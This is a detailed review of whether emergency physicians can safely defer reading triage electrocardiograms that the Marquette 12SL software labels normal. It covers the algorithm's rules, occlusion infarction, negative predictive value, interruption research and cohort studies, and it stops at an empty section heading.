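# Deferring physician review of triage electrocardiograms that the computer reads as normal

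## How a triage electrocardiogram is recorded, read by software and shown to a physician

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Emergency departments record one when a patient's symptoms might indicate a heart attack, often at triage, where a nurse quickly assesses how soon each patient needs a physician. Software in the ECG machine interprets the tracing and within seconds prints a statement such as "normal ECG" or "abnormal ECG". In many departments, a physician must still stop other work to look at every triage ECG, because professional guidance recommends a reading within ten minutes of arrival.

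Deferral means that if the software prints "normal ECG" on a triage ECG, no physician reads it until the patient is assessed. This would spare physicians some interruptions. Critics say the software sometimes labels an ECG normal when the patient is having a heart attack. The practice also raises the question of automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid even when other available information shows it is wrong.

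### From the triage desk to the physician

*Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage Patients* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine at a large academic hospital in Massachusetts. Its emergency department treats more than 130,000 patients a year, about 8,000 of them for acute chest pain. The nurses' protocol calls for an ECG for chest pain, pressure or tightness, weakness, unusual fatigue, palpitations, fainting and shortness of breath. It also includes nausea, vomiting and pain in the jaw, upper back or upper abdomen, because a heart attack can begin with these symptoms. Because the list is so broad, most people who get a triage ECG are not having a heart attack.

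A technician or nurse records the tracing and takes it straight to an attending emergency physician, who screens it for anything that needs immediate treatment. That physician is usually busy with someone else and, as *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* (2018) notes, often does not know the patient. The printed tracing then goes into the chart, where the treating physician looks at it again during the assessment. Later, a cardiologist reads the stored copy and enters the final interpretation in the medical record. A physician's reading that confirms or corrects the computer's statement is called an overread. Deutsch and colleagues judged the software against the cardiologist's overread.

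The software reads about 60% of triage ECGs at this hospital as "borderline" or "abnormal", and a physician would still see those immediately under deferral. It reads the other 40% or so as "normal" or "otherwise normal", so deferral could remove at most about 40% of the interruptions there. This share varies with the patients. In a collection of 39,238 tracings that the manufacturer cites, the same software classed 22% as normal and 6% as otherwise normal.

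### How the software reads a tracing

The software in that hospital was Marquette 12SL, which has been on the market since 1980. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes the program's rules in detail. Engineers wrote the conditions for each statement, and the program prints the statement when a tracing meets them. A neural network instead derives its criteria from a large set of example tracings.

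A standard ECG records ten seconds of the heart's electrical activity in twelve leads, each showing it from a different angle. Each normal beat starts with a small P wave, followed by a sharp QRS complex as the main pumping chambers activate, a fairly flat stretch called the ST segment, and a rounded T wave as the chambers recover. Heart attacks show mainly in the ST segment and the T wave.

The program first finds each QRS complex by adding up the filtered signals from all twelve leads and marking where the sum crosses a threshold. It then groups beats of the same shape, lines them up and takes the median voltage at each instant, which produces one representative "median" beat per lead. GE Healthcare gives the example of five voltages, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100, which have an average of 26 but a median of 10, so a brief disturbance from a patient's movement has little effect on the median. On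 the median beat, the program marks where each wave starts and stops and measures heights in microvolts (µV) from the voltage at the start of the QRS. It measures the ST segment at the J point, where the QRS ends, and again one-sixteenth and one-eighth of a beat-to-beat interval later. At 60 beats a minute, those later points are about 62 and 125 milliseconds after the J point.

The program then applies its if-then criteria to these numbers, first for rhythm and then for shape. For an acute heart attack, the usual limit for ST elevation is 100 µV (one millimetre on the printed paper) in the limb leads and 200 µV in the chest leads over the front of the heart. Height alone is a poor guide, because 91% of 6,014 healthy men in the US Air Force had one to three millimetres of ST elevation in at least one chest lead. The program therefore also compares the ST segment with the T wave, and a larger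 ratio counts as evidence of injury. It also checks for reciprocal depression, which is a lowered ST segment in leads that face the opposite side of the heart. This criterion is met if one lead is depressed by more than 100 µV or three leads are depressed by more than 50 µV.

GE Healthcare acknowledges that, with fixed limits, two tracings with no significant difference between their waveforms can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and end up in different overall classes. According to EMOttawa, an emergency medicine teaching blog, the software receives the patient's age and sex but no history or examination findings. Other manufacturers use their own proprietary rules, so a good result for 12SL does not necessarily apply to their machines.

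### Normal, otherwise normal, borderline and abnormal

Most statements in the 12SL library belong to one of four classes, and the most severe statement determines the class of the whole tracing. "Normal sinus rhythm", a regular rhythm of 60 to 100 beats a minute from the heart's natural pacemaker, gives "normal ECG" if nothing else appears. A rate of 45 to 59 adds the statement "sinus bradycardia" and changes the result to "otherwise normal ECG".

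"Otherwise normal" can cover more than a slow pulse. GE Healthcare gives the example of a tracing with sinus bradycardia, frequent premature beats from the ventricles in an alternating pattern, and left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened main chamber), which makes the tracing "abnormal". Without the hypertrophy statement, the same tracing would print as "otherwise normal" despite the premature beats. It therefore matters a good deal whether a study or hospital counts "otherwise normal" along with "normal", and Deutsch and colleagues counted both.

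The program also has an optional screening mode, off by default, that withholds less serious or less certain statements. These include "possible inferior infarct" and "ST elevation, consider early repolarization, pericarditis, or injury". A tracing that shows only right axis deviation (a shift in the heart's electrical direction) is labeled "abnormal" with the mode off and "normal" with it on. A hospital that plans to defer physician review of ECGs the computer reads as normal would want to know whether the mode is on in each of its machines.

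GE Healthcare describes the software's output as an initial interpretation for a physician to confirm, edit or delete, and warns that a qualified physician must review it. The warning gives no deadline for the review.

### STEMI, OMI and the signs that fall between them

In a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, heart muscle dies from lack of blood. The most urgent kind occurs when a clot suddenly blocks a coronary artery. *The Irreversible March of Time* (2025) describes how injury then begins in the inner layer of the heart wall and spreads outwards. Reopening the artery early saves muscle that the injury has not yet reached. Jollis and colleagues (2022) found in-hospital mortality of 1.8% to 4.3% when patients received treatment within guideline times, and 4.7% to 14.2% when it took longer. Patients who wait longer may also be sicker to begin with, so delay may not explain the whole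 difference. For patients whose heart attack has already caused shock, GE Healthcare cites an estimate of 3.31 extra deaths per 100 treated for every ten minutes of delay.

Physicians have long used the ST segment to decide who needs the artery opened immediately. An ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) is a heart attack in which the ST segment rises above set thresholds. According to *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* (2026), the thresholds in the *Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* apply at the J point in two neighbouring leads, and those for leads V2 and V3 depend on sex and age. The American Heart Association and three other bodies published a fifth edition in August 2026. Heart attacks below the thresholds are called non-ST-elevation infarctions (NSTEMI). According to *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG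 Model* (2026), current guidelines support emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, for STEMI but permit a delay for NSTEMI.

ST elevation is an imperfect sign of a blocked artery. *The Irreversible March of Time* reports that 25% to 33% of NSTEMI patients have a completely blocked artery. In 2018, Smith and Meyers proposed classifying infarctions by the state of the artery instead. *A case series of OMI* (2025) gives their definition of an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) as one with an acutely blocked or nearly blocked coronary artery and no adequate alternative route for the blood, whether or not the ECG meets STEMI thresholds.

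A clot can break up before anyone images the artery, so researchers need a workable test for occlusive infarction. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025), Smith, Meyers and colleagues require a rise or fall in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and a culprit narrowing that needed treatment. They also require reduced flow through the artery. If flow looked normal or went unrecorded, they accept evidence of a large infarction instead, either a very high troponin peak or a part of the heart wall that had newly stopped moving properly.

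Several ECG signs can reveal such an occlusion without reaching STEMI thresholds. One is hyperacute T waves, which are too large for the QRS complex beside them. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (2026) notes that they may appear before any obvious ST elevation. Another sign is a small ST elevation, perhaps half a millimetre, with reciprocal depression in other leads. When the blockage affects the back of the heart, the standard leads may show only ST depression, deepest in V1 to V4. Hyperacute T waves are especially hard for a program like 12SL to interpret, because a taller T wave lowers the ratio of ST segment to T wave, and the program's rules treat a low ratio as a sign of early repolarization, a harmless variant. The program therefore has to rely on reciprocal depression to tell the two apart.

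*Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (2025), which argues for the OMI approach, reports that STEMI criteria catch about 44% of acute occlusions and that a wider set of signs catches 78%, with somewhat more false alarms. It calls the division into STEMI and NSTEMI mainstream. OMI remains a proposal with committed advocates and is not the standard in all guidelines. Three of those advocates (Smith, Meyers and their co-author Herman) hold shares in the company behind an AI model that detects OMI.

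### Why a negative predictive value is nearly always high

Most studies of deferral report a negative predictive value (NPV), the share of computer-normal ECGs that truly lack the finding in question. If *p* is the proportion of patients with the disease, the formula is

NPV = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

Sensitivity here is the share of patients with the disease whose tracing the software does not label normal, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whose tracing it labels normal. As *p* shrinks, so does the last term in the formula, and the NPV approaches 100% almost regardless of how accurate the software is.

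Smith, Meyers and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of first ECGs in American chest pain visits come from patients with an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) that does not meet STEMI criteria. Among 10,000 such patients, about 150 would have a subtle occlusion. The table compares a machine that prints "normal" on 40% of tracings at random with a hypothetical program that prints it on only 10% of occlusions. The last row applies that program to a population in which 30% of patients have a blocked artery.

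| | "Normal" with a blocked artery | "Normal" without one | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, 1.5% blocked | 60 of 150 | 3,940 of 9,850 | 98.5% |
| Better program, 1.5% blocked | 15 of 150 | 3,985 of 9,850 | 99.6% |
| Better program, 30% blocked | 300 of 3,000 | 2,832 of 7,000 | 90.4% |

A machine that classifies electrocardiograms at random can miss 40% of the occlusions and still have a negative predictive value (NPV) of 98.5%. An NPV of 99% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the disease was and how many cases the software missed.

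The NPV is also different from the share of heart attacks that start with a normal ECG. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 heart attacks, of which 30,759 (7.9%) had a normal first tracing. The NPV can still be very high, because far more normal tracings come from people without heart attacks. Immediate review would not have helped every heart attack patient with a normal first tracing, because deferral does harm only if the tracing contains a sign that the physician at triage would have recognised and acted on.

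### Three policies under one name

People who discuss deferral do not always mean the same policy. Deutsch and colleagues mean a delay in which the computer-normal tracing waits in the chart until a physician assesses the patient and reads it. They found no STEMI among 2,275 patients whose tracings the software had called normal or otherwise normal, but they did not test for OMI, and they say they do not mean to encourage physicians to skip the later reading. The delay lasts as long as the patient waits to be seen. Nine of their patients left without being seen, and under this policy no emergency physician would have read their tracings before they left.

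Under a narrower policy, physicians still immediately review the tracing of anyone with chest pain, whatever the computer's reading, and a computer-normal tracing can wait only if the nurse ordered it for another complaint. This defers many fewer reviews, because chest pain was the reason for 58% of the tracings that Deutsch and colleagues studied, and only the other 42% could have waited. The policy also assumes that dangerous cases arrive with chest pain, but GE Healthcare quotes an estimate that half of STEMI patients have no typical episode of severe chest pain.

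The most far-reaching policy requires no separate physician review of a triage ECG that the computer reads as normal. GE Healthcare's guide quotes a study of 855 triage ECGs, which concluded that "eliminating physician review" of those with a normal computer reading may be safe. This could mean only that physicians are not interrupted at triage, or that no physician ever has to read the tracing. Under the broader interpretation, the policy conflicts with the manufacturer's warning that a qualified physician must review every analysis. It also removes the bedside reading, when a physician who has just heard the patient's symptoms might catch what the software missed.

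## How often electrocardiogram review interrupts emergency physicians, and what it costs

Supporters of deferral argue that reviewing each triage ECG takes a physician's attention away from another patient, and that these interruptions lead to mistakes. In *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department*, Winters, Dhillon and colleagues (2022) noted that emergency physicians frequently stop to screen triage ECGs, and hypothesised that computer-normal tracings do not need an immediate reading. The strength of the argument for deferral depends on how many interruptions it would remove and how much harm each one does.

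### How many readings are interruptions

Villarroel, Houghton and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs*, counted triage ECGs for four months at the Massachusetts hospital that Deutsch and colleagues later studied. Technicians stamped the time on each tracing, took it to an attending physician, and stamped it again when they got back to triage. They collected 1,768 tracings, of which the software read 33.7% as "normal" and 11.2% as "otherwise normal". The median trip took 2.8 minutes, and the middle half took between 2 and 4 minutes. The researchers reported 14.6 physician interruptions a day.

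Dividing the 1,768 ECGs by 14.6 a day gives 121 days, about the length of the study, so the researchers seem to have counted every ECG as one interruption. An ECG shown to a physician between tasks would then count the same as one that interrupted a conversation with a patient. The count may also be too low, because the hospital sees about 8,000 chest pain patients a year, or 22 a day. Some probably arrive by ambulance and have their ECG recorded elsewhere in the department, but the technicians may also have missed some triage ECGs.

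Ioannides, Brownstein and colleagues conducted a time-and-motion study, *Quantifying Emergency Physician Interruptions due to Electrocardiogram Review*. A research assistant followed emergency physicians through 20 shifts, about 150 hours in all, and logged each change of task on an electronic device. The physicians reviewed 211 ECGs, or 1.4 an hour. In the zone for sicker patients, the rate was 2.8 an hour, and physicians more often read several in succession. Three quarters of the reviews took less than 30 seconds.

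Ioannides and colleagues counted a review as an interruption only if the physician went straight back to the previous task. By that definition, 102 of the 211 reviews (48%) were interruptions. In 68 of these the physician had been using the electronic medical record, and in 23 the physician had been talking to other staff.

This definition sensibly excludes reviews that fell between two tasks, but it also excludes cases where the physician looks at an ECG and then forgets to resume the earlier task, which may be the most harmful kind of interruption. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* (2023) cites research in which people failed to return to the original task 13% to 18% of the time. The true share of ECG reviews that interrupt something is therefore probably above 48%. In a reply to critics of deferral, *In response to “Emergency physicians should interpret every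 triage ECG”* (2022), Holmes, Winters and Bing cite a figure of 74%.

### What deferral would save

If 44.9% of 14.6 triage ECGs a day are "normal" or "otherwise normal", deferral would spare the department's physicians about 6.6 immediate readings a day. The table shows how this number changes with the policy and with the share of readings that actually interrupt other work. The last row assumes that 58% of computer-normal tracings come from patients with chest pain, as in the sample of Deutsch and colleagues, and still need an immediate reading.

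| Tracings that wait | Readings avoided per day | Interruptions avoided, if 48% interrupt | Interruptions avoided, if 74% interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" and "otherwise normal" | 6.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| "Normal" only | 4.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Both, except for chest pain | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

These figures are for the whole department, not for each physician. They may also be slightly too high, because deferring a normal tracing does not prevent an interruption when the technician is also bringing others that still need review.

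Ioannides and colleagues recorded 102 interruptions for ECG review in 150 hours, or about two every three hours for each physician. If the software there also read 45% of tracings as normal, deferral would spare each physician about one interruption every three hours. This second estimate is probably too high, because the count included all ECG reviews, not only those from triage.

Emergency physicians have many other interruptions. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* cites a range of 5 to 15 an hour. Deferral would remove 6.6 interruptions a day from an entire department, which is as many as one physician would have in 26 to 80 minutes at those rates.

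The time saved is also small. At 2.8 minutes a trip, making 6.6 fewer trips a day would save technicians about 18 minutes. Stephen Smith, an OMI advocate who opposes deferral, assumes on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog that a health care assistant earns $50,000 for 1,800 hours of work a year. At that rate, the 18 minutes would cost about $8.50.

At 30 seconds each, 6.6 readings take a physician about three minutes a day, and the real figure may be lower. Smith says a staff physician needs at most ten seconds per reading. *Ischemic ECG Pattern Recognition to Facilitate Interpretation While Task Switching*, a training course for residents, sets the same ten-second target for recognising a tracing that requires emergency treatment.

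So few minutes would hardly justify a change in policy. Deferral is worthwhile only if switching to an ECG and back makes physicians worse at reading the ECG or at the work it interrupts.

### Whether interruptions make physicians misread the ECG

William Soares and colleagues at the same Massachusetts hospital expected physicians to read ECGs less accurately when doing so interrupted other work. They tested this in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* with 35 emergency physicians, 15 of them attending physicians and the rest in training. The participants watched videos that simulated a medical student presenting complicated patients, and tried to remember the details and think of possible diagnoses. About once a minute, the video paused and they had 15 seconds to decide whether an ECG, a chest X-ray or a set of laboratory results from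 an unknown patient in triage required action.

In the second half, the same physicians watched new videos without interruption and then read a new set of ECGs with no time limit. Each set had 13 ECGs, five of which showed a STEMI. The researchers randomised which videos and ECGs came first, but everyone did the interrupted half first.

Mean accuracy was 89% with interruptions and 91% without them (p = 0.21), so chance could easily explain the difference. The physicians recognised about the same share of STEMIs in both halves, 82% and 81%. They correctly cleared 90% of the other tracings when interrupted and 97% when not (p = 0.07). If interruptions did harm, it was mostly by causing false alarms. The researchers designed the study to detect a ten-point difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller one.

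The fixed order makes the result somewhat harder to interpret. The physicians did the uninterrupted readings second, after practice and with unlimited time. Both advantages should have improved those readings and made interruptions look more harmful than they are, although tiredness could have had the opposite effect. The gap was still only two points, which suggests that physicians can switch to a fairly clear ECG without losing much accuracy.

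However, physicians were less accurate in the interrupted half than in the uninterrupted half on harder tracings, where they rated their confidence at three or less out of five (p = 0.02 for the interaction). They did much worse in both halves on STEMIs affecting the lower wall of the heart.

This matters for computer-normal ECGs because an occlusion the software missed is likely to be subtle. A physician who looks hurriedly in the middle of other work may miss more of these occlusions than the overall accuracy of 89% suggests. A physician who reads the tracing later, at the bedside, might recognise more of them, but heart muscle would be lost during the delay. This is an inference, because the simulation tested recognition of STEMI, not of the subtler signs of OMI.

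After each half, participants took a written test on the patients in the videos. Soares and colleagues used the scores to check whether physicians who remembered more also read ECGs better, and found no relationship. Their main results therefore concern errors in reading ECGs, but the argument for deferral is mostly about the patient whose care the physician interrupts to read one.

### Whether interruptions cause errors in the other task

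The best observational evidence comes from Johanna Westbrook and colleagues' study of prescribing, which Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* summarises. Observers shadowed 36 emergency physicians at a Sydney teaching hospital for 120 hours and recorded every task and interruption. A pharmacist who had not seen these records then checked the physicians' 239 medication orders. The pharmacist found 27 clinical errors, such as choosing a drug that was unsafe given the patient's disease, and 181 legal or procedural errors, such as leaving out a unit.

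When physicians were interrupted while prescribing, their rate of clinical errors was 2.82 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49), but their rate of procedural errors hardly changed. The researchers suggested that interruptions disrupt choosing the right drug more than using the correct abbreviation because choosing a drug takes more thought. This is relevant to deferral because two thirds of the interruptions that Ioannides and colleagues recorded came while physicians were using the electronic record, where they would normally order medication.

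The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 27 errors. The same analysis found that clinical errors were 16 times as frequent after a night of below-average sleep (confidence interval about 5 to 56). An effect that large is hard to believe and suggests that there were too few errors to fit the model reliably. The study also grouped all kinds of interruption together, and a ten-second look at an ECG may be less harmful than a long telephone call.

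A more basic problem is that the observers could not choose which orders were interrupted. A complicated order takes longer to write, which leaves more time for an interruption and more chances to make a mistake. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for the physician's seniority, the department's workload and several other factors, but not for the difficulty of each order.

In an earlier study from Westbrook's group, as Patient Safety Solutions recounts, interrupted tasks at first appeared to take longer than others. But long tasks have more chances of being interrupted, and once the researchers corrected for this, the interrupted tasks turned out to be shorter. The researchers speculated that physicians were hurrying to make up for lost time, which could lead to mistakes.

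Experiments avoid the problem, because researchers decide at random who is interrupted. Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, ran three experiments with residents in Saudi Arabia. In the first, 42 residents diagnosed written cases, and some of them had to stop to solve word puzzles. In the second, with 78 residents, the interruptions were realistic requests in the middle of a case, such as an intern's question about another patient, and the residents could not look back at what they had already read. The third, with 30 residents, added time pressure.

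None of the three experiments found that interruptions affected accuracy. In the second, the interrupted group scored 0.95 and the control group 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 2. Interrupted residents took longer in all three, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second. Alajaji and colleagues cite one earlier experiment, by Monteiro and colleagues, which also found that interruptions slowed physicians without making them less accurate.

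These experiments count against the idea that interruptions generally ruin a physician's reasoning, but the groups were small, and the residents had only one written case, while an emergency physician may have a dozen patients in different stages of treatment. Diagnosis may also be more robust than other tasks, because a physician can reread the chart after losing track of a case but may never recheck an order for the wrong drug. Even for diagnosis the evidence is mixed, since *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites a study in which radiology residents were 12% more likely to make an error in their final reports when interrupted.

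Holmes and colleagues overstate the evidence when they argue for deferral partly because interruptions are known to cause a substantial number of medical errors. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies of distraction in emergency departments and found that only one, probably the Sydney prescribing study, had directly examined errors in the task. The others linked interruptions to outcomes such as workload, stress and fragmented work. The reviewers concluded that the findings do not establish that distractions harm patients. They still recommend reducing low-value interruptions while keeping the ones clinicians need, but note that nobody has shown how well this works. Whether reviewing a computer-normal ECG is a low-value interruption depends on how often the computer misses something urgent.

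The Sydney figures give a rough upper estimate of the errors that deferral might prevent. The estimate assumes that deferral avoids 3.1 interruptions a day, that two thirds of them would have come during computer work, and that all of this work was prescribing. It also assumes that interruptions cause clinical errors to multiply by 2.82. The physicians in Sydney made about one clinical error for every four prescribing tasks, so deferral would then prevent about one clinical prescribing error a day across the department. The real number is likely to be much lower, because physicians spend most of their computer time on other work, such as writing notes and looking up results. Most of the errors would also be minor. The Sydney pharmacists rated 11 of the 27 clinical errors as moderately severe and none as worse.

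## Cohort studies that start from computer-normal electrocardiograms

Between 2017 and 2024, four research groups collected computer-normal ECGs and checked each against a cardiologist's reading or the patient's outcome to find out how often the software misses something urgent. All four concluded that the software's "normal" is very rarely wrong in a way that matters at triage. Stephen Smith, Pendell Meyers and other advocates of the OMI approach replied that the studies were too small and judged the software against the wrong standard.

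### From routine reports to emergency triage

Researchers first asked whether computer-normal ECGs could be trusted in routine reporting. When a patient might wait for a cardiologist's report to arrive by post, Mulcahy, Mulcahy and Reardon (1986) argued in *Can a computer diagnosis of “Normal ECG” be trusted?* that if a computer could reliably identify normal tracings, staff could give the patient a report immediately and save the cost of delivery. The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research's *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* later reviewed the evidence on adults without symptoms. The reviewers thought the best programs might recognise a normal ECG as accurately as a person does, but warned of false negatives and false positives. Evidence from adults without symptoms is a weak guide to triage, where a nurse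 orders the ECG because the patient might be having a heart attack.

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, collected all 855 emergency department triage ECGs recorded at the University of North Carolina over 16 weeks. The Marquette 12SL software labeled 222 of them (26%) "normal ECG". Cardiologists read 13 of those differently. The researchers showed the 13 to two emergency physicians who did not know the purpose of the study, and asked whether anything on the tracing would alter care at triage. If both answered no, the researchers counted the computer's reading as correct.

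One physician would have put one patient in a bed immediately because of the tracing. According to REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*, a review on an emergency medicine teaching site, that patient went home and had a normal stress test the next day, so the one error counted was probably harmless.

With 221 of 222 normal readings correct, the negative predictive value is 99.5%. Hughes and colleagues reported 99%, with a 95% confidence interval of 97% to 99%. An exact calculation gives an interval of 97.5% to 99.99%, so they seem to have rounded down.

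### How many tracings a study needs

REBEL EM notes that Hughes and colleagues needed 379 normal tracings to show with confidence that the negative predictive value was above 99%, but they had only 222. Only five of all the triage ECGs showed a STEMI. The software called none of the five normal, but a program that misses half of all STEMIs would still have about a 3% chance of detecting all five.

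In a 2019 editorial, Litell, Meyers and Smith used figures from their hospital to argue that the sample was far too small. Meyers reprints the calculation in *A man in his early 40s with chest pain a “normal ECG”*. The hospital identifies about 225 heart attacks a year that start in a diseased coronary artery. About 60 are occlusions with clear ST elevation, which they expected the software to catch. The other 165 are NSTEMIs, of which about 40 involve a blocked artery. They guessed that the software would label five of those 40 tracings normal. The hospital records about 24,000 ECGs a year and the software labels roughly 5,000 normal, so about one in 1,000 computer-normal ECGs would come from a patient with an occlusion.

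At that rate, 80% of samples the size of Hughes and colleagues' would contain no missed occlusion, so Litell and colleagues were right that the study could not have detected the problem they described. Their figure of 0.1% is also uncertain, because they estimated the number of missed cases (five) rather than counting them.

Litell and colleagues still preferred to be interrupted to review computer-normal tracings, although they also conceded that an average emergency physician might not notice these five. If physicians recognised half of them, they would have to look at about 2,000 computer-normal tracings for each occlusion they found.

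Smith criticised the same study in *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as "Normal"*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. He took the lower confidence limit of 97% to mean "a good chance" that the software misses 3% of significant abnormalities. This overstates the risk, because 3% is the upper confidence limit and the best estimate is one in 222, or less than 0.5%.

A small study can easily find no emergencies by chance. *Another Inadequate Paper Published on Triage ECGs, whose Conclusions Need Scrutiny*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, discusses a 2018 study by Noll and colleagues that found no STEMI in 538 triage ECGs from eight days. Their department sees about 50 STEMIs a year, roughly one every seven days, so about a third of eight-day periods would have none. Sixteen patients had an NSTEMI, and one patient in the study developed signs of STEMI while still in the department.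 Smith objects that the researchers did not describe the ECGs of the 16 or check how many had a blocked artery.

### Emergency catheterisation as the test

Winters, Dhillon and colleagues used a larger sample and looked at treatment as well as readings. In *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department*, they reviewed the records of 989 adults with computer-normal ECGs, whose average age was 50. Cardiologists read 184 of the tracings (18.6%) differently from the software. The researchers classed 60 of these differences (6.1% of all tracings) as potentially significant. Most involved the ST segment or T wave, and in ten cases the cardiologist noted possible ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). The hospital admitted 21 of these 60 patients.

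The main outcome was cardiac catheterisation within four hours of arrival. In this procedure, a physician threads a thin tube into the coronary arteries to find a blockage and, if necessary, open it. None of the 989 patients had one within four hours. Six had one later, according to Scott (2022) on the podcast Emergency Medical Minute, and two of them needed treatment. One received three stents in a graft from an earlier bypass operation. The other, who already had an outpatient catheterisation planned, was admitted and had bypass surgery. Winters and colleagues concluded that an immediate reading by an emergency physician would not have changed either patient's course in the emergency department.

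The study also covered high blood potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm and sometimes shows on an ECG. Six patients had a level above 6.0 milliequivalents per litre, but cardiologists found a potentially significant change on only one of the six patients' tracings. An immediate reading would probably not have revealed the problem in the other five.

A weakness of the four-hour outcome is that it depends on someone recognising the emergency. If every physician overlooked an occlusion, the patient would not go to the catheterisation laboratory within four hours, and the tracing would count as harmless. The later catheterisations are some reassurance, because a large heart attack would usually have led to one eventually. The patient with a planned procedure evidently had known or suspected heart disease. The three stents are harder to interpret, because an old graft can also block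 suddenly.

Bracey, Meyers and Smith criticised the study in a 2022 editorial. According to Meyers's summary, they objected that fewer than 1,000 cases were far too few, and that the researchers should have checked whether patients had a blocked artery instead of relying on cardiologists' readings. Meyers calls the study "worthless", which goes too far, because if the rate of emergency catheterisation were one in 100, a sample of 989 would almost always include at least one. But the result cannot rule out Litell and colleagues' estimate. If one in 1,000 patients with a computer-normal ECG had a blocked artery, 37% of samples this large would include no such patients.

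Holmes and colleagues, who all co-wrote the original study, replied that their paper listed every patient who had a catheterisation, so readers could judge the few cases of coronary disease for themselves. They also discussed an example from the editorial, a computer-normal tracing where care was delayed because "these ECG findings were not recognized". If a physician had reviewed that tracing and missed the signs, physician review would have failed as well as the software. Holmes and colleagues accepted that the evidence was limited, but argued that large cohort studies were the best available and supported deferral.

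### What zero events in 2,275 tracings can exclude

The Massachusetts study by Deutsch and colleagues is the largest of the four. Between June 2018 and October 2021, with a break of about 18 months for the pandemic, staff collected 1,170 triage ECGs that 12SL had labeled "normal" and 1,105 that it had labeled "otherwise normal". Cardiologists who were unaware of the study disagreed with the software on 74 of the 2,275 ECGs (3.3%), but read none as a STEMI. No patient had a final diagnosis of STEMI or acute coronary syndrome. Acute coronary syndrome includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but has not yet suffered lasting damage.

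Unusually, the study also tested tracings that the computer read as "otherwise normal". Cardiologists changed the reading to "borderline" or "abnormal" for 2.2% of the "normal" tracings and 3.2% of the "otherwise normal" ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Deutsch and colleagues reported an NPV for STEMI of 100%, with a lower confidence limit of 99.6%. The limit can be worked out exactly. If a fraction *q* of computer-normal ECGs really show a STEMI, the chance of finding none in *n* tracings is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest value of *q* that the result allows, by the usual convention, is the one that makes this chance 2.5%:

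(1 − *q*)<sup>2275</sup> = 0.025

*q* = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/2275</sup> ≈ 0.0016

The highest rate consistent with the data is therefore about 0.16%, or one STEMI in every 617 computer-normal tracings. The corresponding lower limit for the NPV is 99.84%, so the published limit of 99.6% is more cautious than necessary. The researchers may have calculated it from the minimum sample they planned to collect for each of the two labels, about 1,000 tracings, which would give a limit of 99.6%.

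Deferral would postpone about 2,400 readings a year at this hospital, based on the earlier estimate of 6.6 a day. A rate of 0.16% would mean about four missed STEMIs a year, and the published upper limit would mean nearly ten. The true number could be zero, but the study cannot confirm this.

The NPV also does not show what share of STEMIs the software misses. Deutsch and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity because they collected no data on abnormal tracings, although they acknowledge that the safety of deferral depends on it. Figures from Dr. Smith's ECG Blog give a rough idea of how uncertain the sensitivity is. Smith writes that his hospital finds about 30 STEMIs a year among 8,000 triage ECGs. If the software called 45% of triage ECGs normal or otherwise normal, as Villarroel and colleagues found at the Massachusetts hospital, then 2,275 such tracings would come from about 5,100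 triage ECGs. At Smith's rate, these would include about 19 STEMIs. Even if the software called none of the 19 normal, it could still miss up to 18% of STEMIs in the long run.

Staff seem to have collected only about half of the eligible tracings. At 6.6 eligible tracings a day, the hospital would have recorded about 4,400 during the 22 months of recruitment. After showing each ECG to a physician, the technician had to print a copy for the researchers and put it in a box. Technicians might have been less likely to do this when the tracing had just prompted an emergency response. There is no evidence that this happened, but losing even a few such tracings would matter because the study's result was zero.

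Some patients also left without a diagnosis. Among those whose ECG the cardiologist read differently from the computer, Deutsch and colleagues list 65 with a discharge diagnosis other than acute coronary syndrome and eight as not applicable, for reasons such as leaving before being seen or against medical advice. The researchers did not follow anyone after the visit, so they would not have known if one of these eight had a heart attack at home.

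The study did not test for OMI directly, but if physicians had found an occlusion below STEMI thresholds during the visit, the patient would normally have received a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, and no patient did. If one computer-normal ECG in 1,000 came from a patient with an occlusion, as Litell and colleagues estimated, a sample of this size would contain two or three on average, and only 10% of such samples would contain none. The absence of such diagnoses is therefore modest evidence that the rate in Massachusetts was lower, or that physicians there sent some of these patients home without recognising the occlusion.

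### Three changes in management near Montreal

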